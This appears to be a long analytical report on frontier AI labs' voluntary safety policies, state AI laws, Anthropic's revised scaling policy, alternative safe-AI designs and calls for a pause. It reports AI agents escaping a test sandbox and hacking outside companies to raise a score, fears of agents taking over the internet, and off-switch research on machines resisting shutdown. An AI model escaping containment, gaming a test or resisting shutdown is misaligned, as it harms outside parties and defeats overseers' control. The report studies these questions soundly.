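Karnofsky argued in his 2026 account that, in the current political climate, governments find it much easier to require practices that AI developers already follow than ones nobody has tried. He reasoned that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety measure can be implemented without slowing the industry.

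California's two attempts at a law support him. State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, with fines based on the cost of the computing used to train it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that report and, according to the law firm ZwillGen, left out many of the stricter requirements. It became law a year after the veto. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of it codifies what major companies already claimed to do.

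CSIS found the same pattern when it compared six state bills with the European code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal. The strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement. New York also removed mandatory outside evaluations after fierce opposition.

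But cost might explain these results just as well as familiarity. SB 53 requires companies to send California regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. Few labs are likely to have sent such summaries to a state government before the law created a way to do it. These duties are new but fairly cheap, whereas an annual audit or a shutdown system could be expensive. Companies also have less reason to lobby against a rule they already follow, so legislators may be responding to weaker opposition more than to evidence that the rule works.

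Illinois is a counterexample. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, California and New York as the three states that have enacted laws on the most powerful models. CSIS reports that the Illinois law, SB 315, requires outside evaluations, even though California and New York had both dropped that requirement and not all labs routinely used such evaluations. The law starts to apply in 2027, so there is no record yet of whether companies comply or the state enforces it.

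Promises to stop are a harder test of Karnofsky's claim. In December 2025 METR found that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Neither California nor New York explicitly requires such conditions, although both require companies to follow their own frameworks. If legislators found it easy to copy anything that most companies had put in writing, we would expect them to have copied these conditions too.

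Karnofsky's claim holds if it covers only what companies actually do. When California passed SB 53, legislators could draw on several published frameworks, but no lab had publicly paused development under its policy, so they had no example to show that a pause was practical. This suggests that a voluntary policy can help turn practices that are easy to adopt into law, but gives legislators much less to work with when it contains a difficult promise that no company has had to keep.

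### The fear that policies would replace stronger measures

Some early critics wanted binding rules or an immediate pause in AI development. They worried that voluntary policies would make companies seem to be handling the problem themselves, giving governments an excuse to impose neither.

METR edited its proposal in October 2023, a month after publishing it, to answer readers with this concern. It added that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend them to replace regulation. It described them as a first step labs could take while governments worked out better rules. METR also wanted to correct the impression that, if the world could achieve an immediate pause, it would see a pause triggered by test results as a good substitute. It acknowledged that its staff had different views on pausing. Christiano wrote that month that a well-enforced global pause would reduce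 the risk further, but that he expected good company policies to make effective regulation more likely.

The strong version of the objection has not held up well. California legislators argued for a law by pointing out that companies already had policies, and New York followed. SB 1047 failed, but only a few labs had policies when Newsom vetoed it, and companies had lobbied hard against it. There is little sign that the policies were decisive in its failure.

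The critics have a better case that the resulting laws are weak. Karnofsky had hoped that, if political will was strong, legislators would treat voluntary practices as a minimum and add to them. California and New York did add some reporting duties, and California also protected whistleblowers, but companies still decide which abilities count as too dangerous. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach". Without company policies to copy, legislators might have written something stricter, or there might have been no law, which the veto of SB 1047 makes plausible.

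### Why the idea spread

Anthropic says its example led others to act, which it calls a "race to the top". OpenAI's quick response is consistent with this. But METR was advising several parties at the time, and the British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. That October, OpenAI announced a team whose work would include writing such a policy. Advice and requests directed at several labs could have produced much the same sequence without any lab copying another. Anthropic probably helped by showing that a policy was workable, but its claim is weak evidence that OpenAI or Google DeepMind would otherwise have done nothing.

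The later companies' policies vary too much for simple copying to explain them all. They would be more alike if those companies had mostly copied the first ones to look respectable, as the hospital study would lead us to expect. METR's December 2025 comparison covers nine common elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting. METR had drawn up its original list from the first three policies, which gave those companies an advantage on this measure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all nine elements, but so did Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The other six companies ranged from eight elements at Amazon to four at Cohere. Cohere and Nvidia concentrated on risks in particular uses of AI instead of only on catastrophes.

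The Paris deadline explains the timing much better. Most of the nine policies that METR added between August 2024 and March 2025 came out within days of the summit, and METR added none in the next nine months. No government could fine a company for missing the deadline, and eight of the twenty signatories never properly met it. Most of the rest presumably responded to a kind of peer pressure that governments had organised, because they would be appearing at the summit alongside companies that had kept the same promise.

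The prospect of regulation probably mattered too, especially at the start. In 2023 OpenAI was calling for governments to license powerful models, and the European Union was rewriting its AI Act to cover them. A company that already had a policy could hope to influence the rules and find them easier to follow. This explanation works less well for the American companies that published their policies in February 2025. By then Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and a new federal administration was hostile to AI regulation. But European officials were drafting their code of practice, so companies that sold AI in Europe still had a reason to prepare.

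The proposal was easy to accept because METR deliberately wrote it both for people who wanted a moratorium and for people who thought it was too early to worry. The two groups could agree on the rule while still disagreeing about the risk. People who expected dangerous abilities soon could see the policy as a way to stop AI development in time, while people who doubted the danger could expect the tests to find nothing and development to continue.

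That appeal alone did not spread the idea widely, since METR's comparison still covered only three policies almost a year after its proposal. The deadline led companies to turn a widely acceptable idea into published documents. But the design helps explain why sixteen companies with very different views of AI could sign the same commitments in Seoul. Unlike a ban or an annual licence fee, a promise triggered by a future test result requires little of a company at first, and a company that thought its models would stay below the thresholds could expect never to have to do more.

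## What the safety policies contain and what happened when they became costly

When labs adopted METR's idea, its most demanding requirements applied only to models with abilities that none yet had. By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well gain some of these abilities within two years. That February, the company dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already given themselves ways to relax their safeguards if rivals took fewer precautions. The companies kept the basic structure of METR's proposal but weakened or removed constraints that could stop them from doing what they wanted.

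### What the policies promise

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of all twelve companies that had published one. Six researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, derived 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For every company and criterion, they published a score, the passages it was based on and a suggested improvement.

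Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion, so a typical company could triple its score by copying promises that other companies had already made.

| Part of the policy | Median company | Best of the twelve on every criterion | Gap (percentage points) |
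|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treatment: safeguards | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysis: measuring risk and setting limits | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The gap is widest in governance. Other industries have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and some AI companies have promised similar arrangements, but few of the others have copied them. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve policies scored zero for internal audit.

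Risk analysis also has a low median score, but in this area even a policy combining the best promises from all twelve companies would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The study suggests that some necessary practices don't exist yet. For example, nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that a new model will help cause a catastrophe, so outsiders would struggle to check a promise to keep that chance below a set figure.

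Missing science may excuse a weak risk analysis but not the lack of an auditor, whom a company that spends billions on computing could easily afford. A more likely obstacle is that an auditor or risk officer with real authority could delay a launch.

The percentages deserve less weight than the comparisons between companies. The criteria come from a framework that one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, helped devise, and the companies never agreed to meet it. The scores also measure what a company has written down, and the company may do more or less than that in practice.

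METR wanted limits that tests could detect and a clear response when a model crossed one. Many companies instead described their limits with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and did not make clear who had the final say.

### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

Companies had made a broader set of promises before METR published its proposal. In July 2023, seven of them agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House, including testing models, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

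*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the companies' commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and each scored at least 60%.

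Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 at zero. A zero means only that the company published no evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some of the signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had less to protect.

High scores are hard to interpret too. One indicator measures whether a company advances AI safety research, which OpenAI was doing long before 2023. Wang and colleagues note that the public can't tell whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, and they blame the commitments' design. The White House set up no way to monitor progress and didn't require companies to report it. Even the early Responsible Care programme made its members assess themselves once a year.

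### Where a policy changed practice

It is hard to tell from public documents whether a safety policy changes daily work. Some of the best evidence that a policy did so comes from Holden Karnofsky, whose main job at Anthropic was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). He is an insider defending his own decisions, but he also describes failures and doubts the value of some of the successes, which makes his account more believable.

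Karnofsky thinks the policy made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak. The policy called for strong defences once a model might help people make biological weapons. He writes that this was largely why researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also says it developed increasingly accurate filters to comply with the policy.

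Once the filters had been invented, engineers had to build them into products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decided who should get exemptions, and made sure that partners selling access to Claude ran the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, but a published goal and an executive responsible for meeting it gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the result justified the effort.

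Karnofsky has a more mixed view of the policy's effect on security. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work and to limit how much data could leave its systems at once, which makes a large model harder to copy. But he worries that the emphasis on protecting weights drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

Staff also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard should stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model. In May 2025, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude all such insiders. The previous version had excluded only those working for a highly sophisticated state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that criminals were more likely to get help with weapons by jailbreaking a model than by stealing one. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic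 made it just before the requirement took effect that month.

In a smaller example, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and extended the testing interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

The next level of safeguards would have been far harder to reach. Staff generally took it to mean protecting models from hackers backed by governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. With the goal so distant, people could either try approaches that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope they wouldn't need to meet the standard soon.

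He concluded that a policy works best when its goals are ambitious but achievable, and worth meeting in many different circumstances. The jailbreak defences fit this rule well. But if a company counts as achievable only what it can do without slowing down, its goals will never force a choice between safety and a launch, which is the choice METR had designed its policies for.

### What Anthropic changed

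Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compare the two versions for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

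| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and release, with an exception if rivals were less careful | No general promise to pause |
| Preventing theft by governments | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain in writing how it has made the risks acceptable | No separate threshold |
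| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Reports on overall risk | Not a regular requirement | Every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

Anthropic removed the researcher threshold two weeks after writing that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed it. The timing was convenient, but the change saved the company little work, because it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

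In return, Anthropic promised more openness. In its risk reports, it must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust that chooses some of its members must both approve the report. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals that the company will grade itself on.

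The company also plans to have outsiders review its risk reports. It must do so only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Karnofsky wanted this requirement to start somewhat earlier. He attributes the delay to the lack of established reviewers and the damage an unreasonable reviewer could do, since Anthropic couldn't easily rebut criticism based on secret information.

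Later revisions tightened some parts of the policy and loosened others. In April 2026 the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this wise, and gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company committed to disclosing redactions but stopped promising to show the full reports to all regular staff, though at least 200 employees must still see them.

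Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite:

- Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that it was high either.
- Governments had done less than the company had hoped, and American politics had turned towards competition and growth.
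- Some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. If a careful developer stopped to work on them alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

Karnofsky added that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement. Announcing that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have obliged the company to stop, so staff were under great pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He didn't think they had reached any unreasonable conclusions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

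### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving a model that can greatly accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such a case, it will match their precautions, delaying if necessary.

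Anthropic also makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards. If a competitor has a significantly better one that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything.

A single careless competitor at the frontier can release Anthropic from both promises to delay. A secretive one can too, because Anthropic needs strong evidence of what its rivals are doing and admits that it often won't have enough. In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic's threshold for adopting the most burdensome safeguards is now every relevant competitor.

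Other labs' policies contained similar exceptions before version 3.0. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to it. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on what others did. A year later, Anthropic drew much the same distinction between what it recommended for the industry and what it would do itself.

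Meta took a less direct approach in its February 2025 framework, assessing whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model already posed might not count. In its study, SaferAI found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and it warned that this could lower standards across the industry. If each of five labs considered itself safe enough when it added little to the danger from the other four, they could all become more dangerous in small steps without breaking their policies.

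METR's original proposal already had this kind of exception, but METR meant it as a last resort that a company would have to admit to using. The Future of Life Institute noted that by June 2026 all four labs had retreated from their pledges to pause.

### The dispute over version 3

For Anthropic's critics, the main issue was trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay from April 2026, thanked the company for announcing in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises, but argued that it had broken commitments people relied on and made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another in future. Such trust matters for safety because labs will slow down together only if each expects the others to keep their word.

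Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that it had always contained an exception for careless rivals. Williams and Freund show that this exception grew. In 2023 it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it applied if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky's reply is therefore a much weaker answer to people who relied on the first version. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting that impression.

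Critics also feared that other labs, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, could now cite its example to weaken their own without publishing anything like its risk reports. Karnofsky doubted that any leading lab would ever have slowed down significantly because of such a policy. He thought that admitting this did little harm and that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse message. The exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind partly support him, because they show that the retreat began before February 2026. Version 3.0 may still have made it easier for labs to continue that retreat.

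A third disagreement was about what a pause would achieve. Williams and Freund thought it would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to act, whereas a report admitting high risk while justifying a release would get much less attention. Karnofsky argued that in the current political climate, a company that paused alone without clear evidence of danger would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He thought a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, but didn't think anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a good rule.

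Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind when the time came. It could keep the promise and then use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much danger it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred.

Even so, they thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its rivals. It could have set a minimum budget or staff for the goals in its roadmap, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. These promises would have been a fairly small burden, so competition doesn't easily explain why Anthropic didn't make them.

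### Reaching the threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for the company to observe or expect AI progress at twice the previous pace, with automation as a plausible major cause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic made the announcement in a document for investors before its stock market listing and relied on expectations about future models.

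METR had already raised the possibility when it reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't yet crossed the threshold.

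METR, an outside group, reviewed confidential Anthropic data and publicly disagreed with the company before the policy required any such review. But readers can't judge the disagreement for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

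According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 defined this threshold much as the old policy defined its highest research threshold, which Karnofsky believed would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down. Under the current policy, Anthropic must instead carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and test its models' behaviour systematically. It must also become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached a version of the jailbreak goal in October, almost three months early, for filters against chemical and biological weapons.

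Anthropic declared the threshold met, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that milder consequences make honest assessments easier. But securities law may partly explain the declaration, since it punishes companies that mislead investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### Decoupling, learning or retreat

Anthropic's old policy changed how the company protected its models, and when the company no longer intended to keep its promise to pause, it said so openly. Decoupling is therefore a poor description of what happened there. For labs that promised and revealed less, the published evidence is too limited to tell whether the term fits.

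Anthropic's changes to its safety policy fit a retreat under competition, which is also close to the company's own explanation. It mostly relaxed the requirements that could have stopped its work, and added reports, reviews and goals that were far less burdensome. Anthropic also learned from experience that its tests couldn't show clearly when a model became dangerous, and that staff responded better to goals they could reach. But learning alone would probably have led it to tighten some demanding requirements as well as loosen others.

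Regulation may have added to the pressure. Eight weeks before version 3.0, California began penalising large developers for breaking their published safety frameworks, which gave them a reason to promise less. The law probably wasn't decisive, because Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with it.

The strongest evidence against a complete retreat is Dario Amodei's announcement on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he described the delay as a precaution and not a response to any incident. The company was also moving more than 100 people from model-building teams to safety and security work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next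 AI model*.

Neither of the promises about competitors seems to have required the delay, so Anthropic apparently chose to hold back when its policy no longer required it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed less worried, and the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. The delay is much shorter than the one Anthropic avoided by rewriting its policy, since Karnofsky had thought meeting the old security standard might mean pausing for years.

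## Proposals labs declined: different kinds of AI and a pause

Some outsiders have asked labs for much more than Anthropic's six-week delay. One group wants labs to build a different kind of AI, designed to be safer than today's language models. Another wants them to pause development of more powerful models. Labs at first turned down both requests, even though the people asking included some of the field's most respected scientists. In 2026, however, the heads of several labs began calling for a slowdown themselves.

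### Assistance games

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argued that developers make a basic mistake when they give a machine a fixed goal. Nobody can write down everything people care about, and a capable machine will pursue the goal as written, sacrificing whatever its designers left out.

Russell's alternative is a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences but starts out unsure what they are. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues set out the mathematics in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In their model, which researchers now call an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine has to learn this from what the person does, which gives it a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction.

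In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the same group worked out when such a machine would let a person switch it off. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine proposes the action and waits, a person who knows what they want will allow it in the good case and switch the machine off in the bad one. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 6, so the machine does best by not disabling the switch.

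The result depends on the person being fairly sensible. If people choose wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2, the same as acting at once. A machine that expects more mistakes than that does better to ignore people's choices. A machine already certain of what people want gains nothing by waiting. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that a machine may also resist shutdown if its designers misdescribe the goals a person might have.

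For years researchers could try assistance games only on tiny problems, because the machine has to reason about every goal the person might have. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues got a larger version working in *AssistanceZero* (2025). Their assistant helps someone build a house in a simplified Minecraft, without knowing at first which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the person has in mind. With its help, people needed fewer actions to finish. This is progress, but the assistant only places and removes blocks, and a lab's customers want help with writing and software.

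Google knows about the idea, since Anca Dragan, who co-wrote both the 2016 and 2025 papers, leads its work on AI safety and alignment. RLHF, which also learns from people's choices, is loosely related to assistance games, but the finished chatbot doesn't explicitly track how unsure it is about its user's goals.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposed proving that a system is safe before anyone uses it. Its 17 authors included Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks.

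The design has three parts besides the AI itself. For an AI that runs a power grid, the first would be a world model, a mathematical description of how the grid responds to each command and how uncertain that response is. The second is a specification, which defines what counts as safe, such as keeping the chance of a major blackout below 1 in 10,000 each year. The third is a verifier, which checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification. Engineers could rely on the proof without understanding the AI's internal workings.

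In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved some safety properties of small neural networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency later set aside £59 million for a programme, led by Dalrymple, to develop the approach for uses such as power grids.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof about a world model is only as reliable as the model. He argued that nobody can describe people, biology or a whole society accurately enough for a proof to rule out serious harm. AI that writes proofs should make the verifier's job easier, but it won't show whether the description of the world is correct. General chatbots are especially hard to verify because nobody knows how to completely specify a harmless conversation.

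### Scientist AI

Bengio proposes building a non-agentic AI, one that would explain the world but have no goals of its own and take no actions. He and his colleagues described this "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system would generate theories that could explain the data. Another would answer questions by weighing all the plausible theories, and give each answer as a probability.

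A lab could use such a system as a guardrail to check an ordinary agent's proposed actions. Suppose three theories about an action's effects fit the data.

| Theory | Chance that it is true | Chance of serious harm if it is true | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 2% |

A system that relied only on the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%. The Scientist AI combines all three theories and estimates it at about 2.3%, so it would block the action if the limit were 1%.

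In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to build the system. It started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. It planned to demonstrate the method using openly available models, then persuade companies or governments to pay for larger versions. A paper by Bengio and colleagues, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), had tested such guardrails only in a very simple simulated game.

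Critics doubt that a powerful AI would remain non-agentic for long. A user could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer and ask again, so that the user and the AI together would act as an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued on economic grounds that companies that build agents should beat companies that don't, because an AI that acts for itself is faster and more useful than one that waits for a person. Bengio's guardrail partly answers this objection, since it lets companies keep their agents.

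### Why labs kept the designs they had

No large lab has announced that it will replace its main models with any of these three designs. The obvious explanation is that the designs are incompatible with what the labs have already built. Labs have spent billions of dollars on language models and the software, staff and products that go with them, and they would have to redo much of that work to adopt any of the designs.

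Labs may also have declined Scientist AI because it would mean giving up the agents they sell, but that can't explain why they declined the other two proposals. An assistance game produces an agent, and the guaranteed safe approach could too, as long as the agent stayed within limits that engineers had proved safe.

No lab has seen any of the three designs match a leading chatbot at ordinary work, so a manager could reasonably refuse to bet the company on them. Yet RLHF had only produced backflips and Atari scores in 2017, and OpenAI still paid for years of further work. It could do this cheaply because RLHF trained the same kind of neural network that its researchers already used. Incompatibility and weak demonstrations reinforce each other, because a convincing test of a new design would need a lab's computing power, and a lab has little reason to use it on something that doesn't fit its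 products.

RLHF was also easy to try on a small scale, while a safety guarantee is harder to try piecemeal, because a proof that covers half of an agent's behavior doesn't show that the rest is safe.

Testing Scientist AI as a guardrail would be one way to separate these explanations. The guardrail would leave a lab's main model unchanged, and Google has already added an isolated critic to Chrome. If LawZero showed that its guardrail caught more harmful actions than labs' existing filters at a similar cost, incompatibility would be a weak reason to decline it. Without that evidence, incompatibility is probably a large part of why labs declined, but it may not be the only reason.

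A lack of credibility does not explain why labs declined these proposals. Few people in the field are as eminent as Russell and Bengio, and their reputations helped them raise money and get governments' attention. Christiano was a graduate student when he proposed approval-directed agents, yet his work changed labs' products far more than theirs did.

### Two public appeals to stop

On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including Russell, Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if labs didn't quickly agree to pause.

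Tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the letter "changed nothing", because no lab could be confident that others would stop too. Altman said it lacked technical detail about what to pause, but added that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI in July 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but it didn't commit them to anything.

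Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett soon proposed a more workable pause. In their scheme, as Felstead describes it, evaluators test each model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other labs, which stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the developer has dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Unlike the 2023 letter, the scheme sets conditions for starting and ending a pause.

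The institute made a broader appeal in October 2025. It asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Over 50,000 people had signed the statement when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The chief executives of the leading labs did not sign, and their companies kept trying to build more capable systems.

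### Labs start asking for a slower pace

Eight months later, Anthropic became the first lab to change its public position. On 4 June 2026, it called for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but thought that pausing alone would mostly change which company was in front.

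On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused its training in response.

A week later, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, Dragan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, so it wasn't simply a staff revolt.

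On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet.

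Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing means taking long enough to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that the company has done so, and that it doesn't mean halting training.

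Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals that day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

### Finding a limit that labs could share

An agreement to slow down needs a way to measure each lab's progress. In November 2026 Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Researchers usually report its logarithm, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score about 0.69.

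*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central part of the proposal. Pachocki expected important new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wanted developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone was a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

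Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, though he said this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take OpenAI 11 months at the older rate but about seven weeks at the newer one, so labs would have little time to negotiate a limit in that range.

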